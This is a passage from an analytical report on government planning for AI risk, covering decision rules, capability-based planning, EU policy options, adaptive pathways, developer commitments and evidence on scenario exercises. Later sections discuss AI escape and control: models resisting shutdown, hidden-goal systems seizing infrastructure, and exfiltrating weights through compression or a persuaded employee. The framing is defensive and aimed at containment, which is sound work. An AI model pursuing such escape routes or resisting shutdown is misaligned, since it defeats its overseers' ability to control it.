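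The objection seems right about counting scenarios. Suppose the government's staff replace the cooperative future with three similar ones, in which the rivals sign a treaty in 2028, 2030 or 2032. If the scores stay the same, A's average rises to 68, against 67 for C and 60 for B, so A now wins although nobody has learned anything about the world. Maximin and minimax regret ignore such duplicates, but one extreme scenario can decide the result under either rule, so the government would have to defend including it.

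A more honest analysis would show how the choice depends on the probabilities. If the other two futures are equally likely, B has the best average when the chance of cooperation is below about 38%, C when it is between 38% and 56%, and A when it is higher. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 40% or 55% can still agree on C. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a similar study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, in which Robalino and Lempert measured regret across 1,611 combinations of assumptions, then mapped which policy did best under different probabilities.

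### Regret and the list of options

Regret also depends on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds policy D, an all-out effort to win the AI race, which scores 90 if the rivals race and 10 in the other two futures. The best score in a race is now 90 instead of 60, so C's largest regret rises from 15 to 40, while B's stays at 30. B therefore replaces C as the minimax regret choice, even though the scores of B and C haven't changed and D's own maximum regret of 80 is too high for it to be chosen.

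Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to a spoiler candidate in an election. An older rule, the domain criterion, chooses the policy that has the highest average under the largest share of possible sets of probabilities, much as an ordinary election chooses the candidate with the most votes. In the original table, B has the highest average under 58% of the sets, A under 25% and C under 17%. If officials wrote three slightly different versions of B that split its share evenly, each would get about 19% and A would win.

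Under approval voting, each set of probabilities counts as a vote for every policy whose average score reaches a fixed floor. With a floor of 50, B gets votes from 100% of the sets, C from 86% and A from 57%, and adding variants of B takes no votes away from the original. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer robust satisficing with a fixed floor to the regret measures that RAND's researchers usually use. They add that a catastrophe is bad by a fixed standard, whether or not anyone could have prevented it. If every policy scored 5 in some scenario, all would have zero regret there, and a planner who looked only at regret would have no reason to search for a better policy.

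Regret still helps a government that must choose when no policy reaches the floor. There is little evidence about how well any of these rules works for decisions whose results take decades to appear.

### Capability-based planning

Governments can also compare the abilities they would need in a crisis, instead of comparing whole policies. Defence and homeland security planners already use this method, called capability-based planning. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to AI in August 2026.

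They chose four classes of threat and, for each class, three questions with two possible answers, which gives eight combinations per class. They then looked for scenarios to fit each combination, preferring more severe ones when several fitted.

| Threat | Questions that separate the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Do few or many actors have the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI improved itself? |
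| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is that person authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Is it intended? Is it authorised? Do few or many actors have the AI? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Is it intended? Do few or many actors have the AI? Does the AI act without human approval? |

The questions guard against a problem with an earlier American list of emergency capabilities. That list favoured responses to terrorism because 12 of the 15 scenarios its planners used were about terrorism.

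A capability here is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off access to a deployed AI model. For each capability in each scenario, the raters answered three yes-or-no screening questions: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rated its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply whichever decision rule it prefers to the same ratings.

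| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It is needed, helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human existence |

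The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated by at most two people. Most of the five rules produced similar priorities, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If that held for all 65, a government could start work before its members agreed on how cautious to be. Mengesha and colleagues call the finding tentative, and the similarity may come partly from the rules, because four of them count partial effectiveness. The fifth requires a decisive effect, and it changed the order considerably. Under it, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model counted in 32%.

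The no-regret rule also deserves a stricter definition. It ranks capabilities by the number of scenarios in which they help without severe side effects. A capability that helped in 20 scenarios and did severe harm in five would therefore rank above one that helped in 15 and never did harm. A planner who wants actions she will not regret should also check the scenarios that the rule leaves out of the count. (Even a capability that always helps can have high regret in the technical sense, if the money would have achieved more elsewhere.)

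Ranking capabilities one at a time can also mislead because a response may need many of them at once. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. If each had an independent 90% chance of being ready, all 12 would be ready only 28% of the time. A government that bought only the six highest-ranked capabilities might have no working response to such a scenario. It would do better to acquire everything needed for one of these scenarios before partly preparing for all of them.

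The pilot's raters also judged that governments would need a capability but be unable to improvise it in 62% of the cases they considered for loss of control, compared with 36% for cyberattacks. Agencies already handle cyberattacks, so a government with little money might reasonably prepare first for loss of control. But the raters had to guess what an untested government could do, and they all belonged to the research team.

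Two of the team's recommendations cost little and do not depend on the exact ratings. Governments can name a lead agency for each kind of crisis now and check whether it has working contacts at AI developers, their suppliers and allied regulators.

### Twenty policy options for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used its five scenarios, from Plateau to Take-off, to choose policies for the European Union. CFG's *AI Preparedness* starts with more than forty policies, drawn mainly from earlier research on Europe and AGI. Seven staff members separately scored each policy from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also judged how well it would work in each scenario, said how confident they were in recommending it, and named their ten favourites overall.

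CFG kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and to the top-ten votes. It rated six as very urgent:

- a single European capital market;
- AI experts in government on close to industry pay;
- zones where companies can get permits for data centres quickly;
- AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure;
- research to make AI models harder to misuse;
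- basic research on AI safety.

The case for hiring experts is perhaps the strongest, because a government needs people who understand the technology whether it is regulating a monopoly, negotiating a treaty or deciding that a warning is false. The capital market is riskier, because CFG itself rates it politically difficult and less urgent if progress slows.

The scores come from seven colleagues at the organisation that wrote the scenarios, so they are weaker evidence of robustness than a test by outsiders would be. Staff also scored the options one by one, even though CFG warns governments against picking individual options because the options work as a system. For example, a proposed international AI laboratory would need computing power from the new data centre zones. CFG acknowledges that its scoring does not capture such connections. Before committing to all twenty options, a government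 should ask which would still be worth having if the others failed.

### Policies whose effects reverse

CFG warns that the same policy can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another. Its staff flagged an option as potentially controversial when at least three of the seven saw serious risks in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about. But CFG does not name the flagged options, which would have been some of the most useful information for a minister.

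Some actions that look useful across scenarios could backfire. CFG rates building data centres faster as important in all five scenarios, including Diplomacy, where the data centres could help countries verify an agreement. But Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection to Plan A applies here too, because the extra data centres would become dangerous if the agreement collapsed. The effect of AI-powered cyber defence could vary even more between scenarios. It would be valuable against human hackers, but in the British government's Take-Off scenario, AI systems with hidden goals already control critical infrastructure, and using AI for cyber defence might have helped to put them there.

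Another example is restricting open models, which could prevent crimes in a future where anyone can download a dangerous system, but increase dependence on a few companies in a future like Big AI. If these were the only two possible futures, and the policy did 20 points of good in the first and 30 points of harm in the second, it would help on average only if the first were more than 60% likely. Averaging the two effects into one robustness score would hide that they point in opposite directions, so planners should record whether a policy helps or harms in each scenario.

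Planners can then try to change the policy to do less harm in the bad case. CFG recommends research on making open models resist misuse, which could reduce pressure to ban them, though it admits that complete protection may be technically impossible. For cyber defence, a government could let AI find and repair flaws while keeping a way to run the power grid without it. If no redesign works, the government can prepare the policy but wait for evidence about which scenario is unfolding before adopting it.

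### Plans that change with events

Flood planners have long made decisions of this kind, because defences take decades to build and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published by Britain's Environment Agency in 2012, sets out several sequences of measures for protecting London, such as repairing the existing walls, then raising them, then building a new barrier. Engineers monitor the sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators. If conditions change faster than expected, the agency can bring the next step forward. In 2023 it moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

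Planners call such sequences adaptive pathways. For each measure, they estimate the conditions under which it would stop working and note which later measures it would make easier or rule out. They then choose signposts to monitor so that they can switch measures in time. An AI pathway might begin with incident reporting, move to compulsory testing and end with a power to halt training. To keep the last step available, a government would have to pass the law granting that power well before using it.

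Waiting can save a lot of money. Suppose full protection costs £100 million. The government could instead spend £10 million on plans and legal powers, then pay the £100 million only if a signpost appears, which has a 30% chance. Its expected cost would be £40 million. If missing the signpost led to £500 million of damage, waiting would still cost less on average unless the government missed the signpost more than half the times it appeared.

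The signpost has to come early enough for the response to be ready. METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled roughly every three months between March 2024 and February 2026. Suppose a government thinks AI will become dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, and that its response needs a year of preparation. At that pace, the measure would double four times in the year, so preparation would have to start when AI could complete 10-hour tasks. The measure had already reached 12 hours in February 2026. Faster progress would require an earlier signpost.

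Different policies also need different signposts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report, distinguishes between when an AI ability first exists, when widely available products use it and when it visibly affects society. Security measures should respond to the first, because a dangerous model can do harm before anyone sells it. Labour and education policies can wait for economic effects. In American factories, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity, though AI could spread much faster.

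The Thames is easier to monitor than AI because anyone can measure a river, while developers hold most of the information about their unreleased models. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) borrows adaptive governance from climate and environmental policy, and emphasises that policymakers need current information and should expect abrupt changes that spread quickly between connected systems. If developers can withhold that information, policymakers who follow an adaptive plan may react late.

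Badly chosen signposts cause problems. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed warnings let harm build up. It also cites climate experiments in which people stopped cooperating to avoid a disaster when they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, even if they would have preferred to cooperate. This favours a simple signpost that everyone can observe over a more complicated one that tracks the danger slightly better.

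### If-then commitments

AI developers' if-then commitments pair a signpost with a response. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if tests find that a model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the developer strengthens its security, limits how people can use the model and monitors it in real time. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a threshold had been crossed. A useful commitment therefore has to cover inconclusive test results.

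*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a company can release a model quickly while claiming to be as careful as its competitors, because outsiders often cannot compare or audit companies' thresholds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that companies write the commitments, choose the tests and report on themselves.

Companies can also change the commitments later. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks undisclosed changes to developers' safety policies, found that Anthropic had removed a commitment to delete a model's weights. Anthropic had announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but had not mentioned this one. The study also quotes a promise to delay development until there is a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The leading American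 companies were recently about two months apart at most. If two months is not a significant lead, this promise might not bind any of them.

Anthropic argues in its defence that commitments should be achievable in the current environment. This is a serious argument, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But it means that voluntary commitments are weakest in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A government that relies on them should expect them to work better in Plateau or Diplomacy than in Arms Race.

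On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay containing the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on how people build and govern it and is not a fixed probability. Still, a pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from using a model internally. The fictional company OpenBrain exploits this distinction between release and internal use in *AI 2027*, so a government should ask whether a commitment covers both.

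Governments also need to be able to act when a company reports a problem. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU and California now require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. These laws rely on someone in government to work out what happened and contain it, but they do not specify who.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* proposes a public registry to close such gaps. An independent panel would write a set of crisis scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for plans that conflict or depend on something nobody has promised. Companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. The registry would also need the power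 to reject vague plans, because companies would still have an incentive to file them.

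## Limits shared by simulation and deduction

A registry of crisis plans is worth building only if people plan better after thinking through scenarios. Many organisations assume they do, but few researchers have tested it. *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) reports that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely shows how a particular step produces a benefit. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 ways to build scenarios, few of which anyone has tested.

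### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on almost twenty years of forecasts by political experts. "Foxes", who combine many small ideas and change their minds more easily, usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. The book also describes one of the best-known tests of scenario exercises, which went badly. Tetlock had some experts work through detailed scenarios, including several ways Canada might break up over independence for Quebec.

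Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when experts were simply asked whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. After the experts had judged each detailed scenario separately, the total averaged 158%, and 209% for foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible while they were thinking about it, much as detail leads people to commit the conjunction fallacy.

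Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't correct the error. Suppose an expert first gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. After imagining several kinds of break-up, she gives 85% to staying together and a total of 73% to the break-ups. Dividing both figures by 1.58 makes them add up to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 46%, more than twice her original estimate. In Tetlock's study, foxes who rescaled their answers were no more accurate than hedgehogs. Econlib (2006) adds that foxes who specialised in the topic did worst. Hedgehogs dismissed any scenario that didn't fit their theory, and their scores did not change, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*.

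Organisers of AI workshops should worry that the open-minded specialists they most want to invite may be the easiest for scenarios to mislead. However, Tetlock tested whether scenarios improve people's probability estimates, and a planner can test a policy against a scenario without estimating how likely the scenario is. Organisers who also want forecasts from participants can collect them before the workshop starts.

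Tetlock later worked on a more encouraging experiment, described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). The researchers randomly gave forecasters 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability, or no training. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, but also warned against predicting too much change and giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The forecasters then predicted events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

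Scenario training made people slightly more accurate than no training, and probability training worked slightly better still. Mellers and her colleagues used an error score on which 0 is perfect and always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. In the first week of a question, people working alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The scenario course combined several lessons, so its warnings may have helped more than imagining scenarios did. The questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, so the result is weak evidence about plans for 2040.

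Consultants often promise that scenarios will cure overconfidence. In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker reported that business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios. He suggested that one bias, people's readiness to believe a detailed story, counteracts their overconfidence. But his study had no control group. In a 1996 study that had one, Kuhn and Sniezek found that psychology students became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts after reading scenarios.

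For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran workshops at a state transport department, a port and a federal agency, where invited experts judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over a thirty-year horizon. Each expert worked on one scenario in a small group before hearing what the other groups had concluded from theirs. At the port, 70% of the experts' judgements changed, but their average confidence barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%.

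When experts changed their judgements, the changes tended to follow the scenario they had worked on. If a group found a project useful in its scenario, 63% of the judgements its members changed became more favourable, compared with 47% across all projects. An official who reads only Take-Off may therefore favour different policies from a colleague who reads only Slow Burn, although neither has learned which scenario is more likely. Experts who were already certain changed their judgements roughly half as often as the others.

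At the federal agency, the share of choices for the least flexible kind of investment fell from 65% to 50% after experts had considered several scenarios. This is the most useful result for planners who want to keep their options open. But the same 27 experts made all 351 choices, so the evidence is weaker than 351 independent choices would provide. The workshops also had no control group, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

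Laboratory studies have found other benefits. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, scenario analysis helped players in a business simulation abandon a strategy that had stopped working. *Adapting scenario planning to create an expectation for surprises* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which a modified method prompted people to consider more extreme outcomes. Neither result shows that people became better at judging which extreme outcomes are worth spending money on.

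The World Economic Forum (2023) suggests that the findings on overconfidence conflict because researchers used different kinds of scenario exercise. That seems plausible, but it means that success with one of the 23 kinds is poor evidence that the others work.

Organisations can also carry out a planning exercise and ignore the result. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios. Many treated the work as a formality, and only some could identify a change in their investments or risk management.

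None of these experiments was about AI policy. The nearest equivalent, *Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026), compared the published rules of five Australian universities with 15 scenarios, giving 75 cases. The scenarios range from AI helping a student with a task such as drafting to AI acting on its own, for example by representing a student in an appeal.

| What the AI does | Cases | Cases the rules could settle |
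|---|---|---|
| Assists a person | 25 | 16 |
| Carries out a task that a person delegates | 25 | 4 |
| Acts on its own | 25 | 0 |

In most of the unsettled cases, the rules named somebody to ask but did not say how that person should decide. Poudyal did the scoring alone, but a university can check any of these gaps by reading its own rules. The study supports using scenarios to find gaps in written plans, which is a weaker claim than saying that scenarios improve judgement.

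### What planning sets leave out

A government can prepare badly for a disaster even when it has roughly foreseen it. Pandemic influenza was the top item on Britain's risk register, but the plans for it did not allow for symptomless spread, which occurred with COVID-19.

Adding more diseases to the register might not have helped. SARS, a close relative of COVID-19, spread mainly from people who were already visibly ill, so a plan based on SARS could have contained the same mistake. The planners needed to vary whether people can infect others before they know they are ill. The equivalent in AI planning might be whether a dangerous model shows any warning sign before it acts.

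The case doesn't prove that a broader set of scenarios would have saved many lives, since nobody can rerun 2020 with a different plan. People also remember it because the plan failed, and pay less attention to plans that worked. Even so, Mengesha and colleagues note that an official review recommended that Britain prepare for a wider range of scenarios and look more closely at how one failure leads to another.

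Twelve of the 15 American planning scenarios concerned terrorism. The other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic, so the problem was too much emphasis on terrorism more than the omission of natural disasters.

The imbalance still matters if planners rank capabilities by counting scenarios. Suppose one capability helps in all 12 terrorism scenarios and no others, while another helps in all three natural disasters and five of the attacks. The first ranks higher, 12 to eight, even if hurricanes and pandemics kill far more people. But the count alone can't show that the imbalance made the United States handle any particular disaster worse, because many capabilities, such as spare hospital beds, are useful after both a bomb and an earthquake.

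The AI scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues designed to avoid this problem still lean toward fast AI progress. Each could happen in at least two of the British government's five possible worlds for 2030, but most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A government that used the set would therefore prepare more thoroughly for fast progress than for slow.

Sometimes scenario writers predict a development correctly and their managers reject it. In 2005 a team at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote scenarios for the next twenty years that included a larger role for private companies in space. Many of the centre's leaders considered commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own. A private company carried NASA astronauts into orbit in 2020. Chermack and colleagues report that the rejected ideas later influenced the centre, but their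 account comes partly from someone who had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, and it can't show what would have happened without the scenarios.

Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. Somebody else may be able to list a few of them, and planners can roughly estimate how much they have missed by asking two teams to work separately. Suppose one team finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's threats, so it may have found about half of all threats, which would put the total at about 30. Together the teams listed 25, so about five would remain that neither found.

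Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The calculation works only if the teams think independently and every threat is equally easy to find. Two teams of AI researchers, or two copies of one language model, would list too many of the same threats, which would make the list look nearly complete. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum for the total number of threats.

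### Predicting future discoveries

Even a perfectly diverse team could not list everything that matters, if the philosopher Karl Popper is right. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper starts from the premise that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, he reasons, so nobody can predict the course of history that way either.

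The second premise is the important one. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates it in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the axle, and in doing so invents it. In general, anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it.

Popper did not think this ruled out every prediction about society. People who don't know the answer to a question can often predict that someone will find it. METR could extend its trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete without knowing which training methods would continue it. The experts who gave AI a 60% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem could make that estimate without having a proof.

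Such forecasts are less useful when a plan depends on the content of the discovery. Suppose a secret project under Plan A has a thirtieth of a leading company's old computing power, but finds a way to train models with a hundredth of the usual amount. It could then do as much as a company with more than three times the old computing power. Planners can include this possibility in a scenario, but they can't describe the method or say how inspectors would recognise it.

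The best reply is to prepare general capacities that would help with many discoveries. A bank that can quickly replace its encryption is better prepared whether a quantum computer, a mathematician or an AI model breaks the current one. In the AI pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the capabilities needed only in the very worst scenarios were all ways of containing computing power, models, products already in use or infrastructure. If a fuller study confirmed this, a government could prepare for many extreme events with a fairly short list of capabilities. But choosing a general capacity still means guessing where the trouble will come from. The ability to replace encryption, for example, would not help against a new method of persuasion.

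*Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (2025) proposes using AI to make scenario planning faster and less expensive, which would let planners consider more possibilities. Popper's argument would still apply, because he extended it to calculating machines as well as people. An AI that could fully describe next year's discovery would have made it this year. The surprise would come earlier, and officials would gain time only if the developer told them before everyone else, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses they found in cryptography.

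### Agents more capable than the planner

A different problem arises when the planner has to predict the actions of an AI that is better at planning than she is. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem because an author can't work out the plans of a character much more intelligent than the author.

Simulation and deduction are both limited because planners can't fully predict the actions of an AI more capable than they are. In chess, for example, anyone who could predict every move of a top program could play those moves herself and would be just as strong. A weaker player therefore can't predict them all, no matter how many practice games she plays against friends pretending to be the program. Similarly, a person who plays a superintelligence in a tabletop exercise can use only ideas that occur to a person. Backward induction requires the planner to list the AI's options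 and identify the best one, which a less capable planner can't always do.

Practice games can still expose weak safeguards. If an ordinary person playing the AI finds a way around a safeguard, a more capable AI could probably find it too, so the safeguard needs repair. Planners learn much less when nobody finds a way, and they should treat what the players managed as the least the AI could do.

The planner can also predict some things about the AI without predicting its moves. For example, she may expect to lose to a chess program because she knows it is trying to win. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things to help achieve them, such as resources and protection from being switched off. A planner who accepts this can prepare for an AI that resists shutdown even if she doesn't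 know its final goal. But the argument assumes that the AI pursues goals consistently over time. It also indicates only what the AI would attempt, and a defender usually needs to know how as well.

A more reliable approach is to limit what the AI can do. Even a perfect chess player with only a king will nearly always lose to a competent amateur with a king and a queen. The model in *AI 2027* takes up about 2.5 terabytes. If a data centre's outgoing connection were capped at one megabyte a second, copying the model out would take about 29 days, however intelligent it was.

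The limit applies only to the routes the planner has thought of. A model that could compress itself to a quarter of its size would need only about a week, and an employee it had persuaded to carry out a hard drive might need an afternoon. Unlike chess, the physical world has no complete list of possible moves. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on a computer program that searched for a circuit able to produce a regular signal. One of the circuits it found worked as a radio instead, picking up signals from nearby computers. The program was far less intelligent than its designers, but it found a circuit that used an input they hadn't known was there.

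Planners could ask another AI to look for such routes. A capable model may notice many that people miss, and every real route it finds is worth closing. Finding no more routes is harder to interpret, because a model weaker than the system they fear may miss the best one, and planners would need a reason to trust that an equally strong model isn't withholding it. Some of the most useful limits therefore don't depend on finding every route. A slow connection combined with a monitor that works differently gives people time to notice an escape they failed to foresee.

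### Indirect effects over long horizons

Even if a planner predicted every discovery and outwitted every AI for the next ten years, she might not know whether her plan would make the world better, because its effects would continue after that. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple cluelessness about the consequences of an action from complex cluelessness. In the simple kind, a planner might help a stranger across a road and delay a few drivers, which slightly changes when people meet and eventually which children they have. One of those children could become a tyrant or cure a disease, but the same is true if she walks past the stranger. Because she has no reason to expect better unforeseen effects from either choice, those effects cancel out on average, and she can decide by the effects she does foresee.

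In the complex version, she has reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions and can't tell which are stronger. One example is the chatbot training method that Paul Christiano co-invented. Its critics argue that it made AI more profitable and so sped up the race. Christiano argued in 2023 that its overall effect was probably good, partly because it let safety researchers move on to harder problems. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to assume the effects cancel out.

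When a policy's indirect effects could be much larger than its foreseeable ones, small differences in probability can determine whether it is worth adopting. Suppose a policy does 10 points of foreseeable good, and its indirect effects will be either 1,000 points good or 1,000 points bad. If the good result has a 50% chance, the indirect effects average zero and the policy is worth 10. At 55% it is worth 110, and at 45% it is worth −90. The policy is worth adopting only if the chance is above 49.5%, and nobody can estimate the indirect effects of an AI law that precisely.

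In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considers a planner who uses a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Under one plausible rule, she must reject an option only if some alternative is better under every probability in the range. If her range is 45% to 55%, the rule lets her either adopt the policy or reject it. Mogensen argues that the same reasoning could prevent someone from saying that a charity distributing malaria nets does more good than one granting wishes to sick children.

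One reply is to shorten the horizon. Derbyshire and colleagues point out that the near future is easier to forecast because fewer kinds of change have time to happen. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes a way to use this by combining long-run scenarios with probability forecasts of particular events. Forecasters could, for example, estimate the chance of a US–China agreement on inspections by 2028 even if nobody can say what 2040 will be like.

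Experts' long-range accuracy also depends on the subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell faster with time on topics where experts had no advantage even over shorter periods. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts predicted the known AI results better than superforecasters did. This is mildly encouraging, but there were only four such results.

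A short horizon makes forecasting easier, but later effects will still happen, and a government that cares about the next generation can't justify ignoring them just because they are hard to estimate. Ten years also may not be a short horizon. If AI does ten years' worth of research in one, forecasting the next year could be as hard as forecasting the next decade used to be.

Another reply is to choose actions whose good effects are likely to last and whose bad effects people can undo. Preventing extinction is the clearest case, because extinction is permanent and survivors can correct many other mistakes. This doesn't fully answer Mogensen, since a planner could still wonder whether the future people create will be good. Most people would accept that risk. It is harder to tell which policy makes extinction less likely, and the planner may be as clueless about that as before. An early pause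 could give researchers time, or it could hand the lead to a less careful country.

Keeping options open helps because later governments will know more, but it can have indirect effects. A law that allows officials to halt AI training could stop a dangerous project in 2030, but a later government could use it to punish a company that had criticised the president. Requiring a judge to approve each order within a day, and parliament to renew the law every few years, would reduce that danger while keeping the power to halt training.
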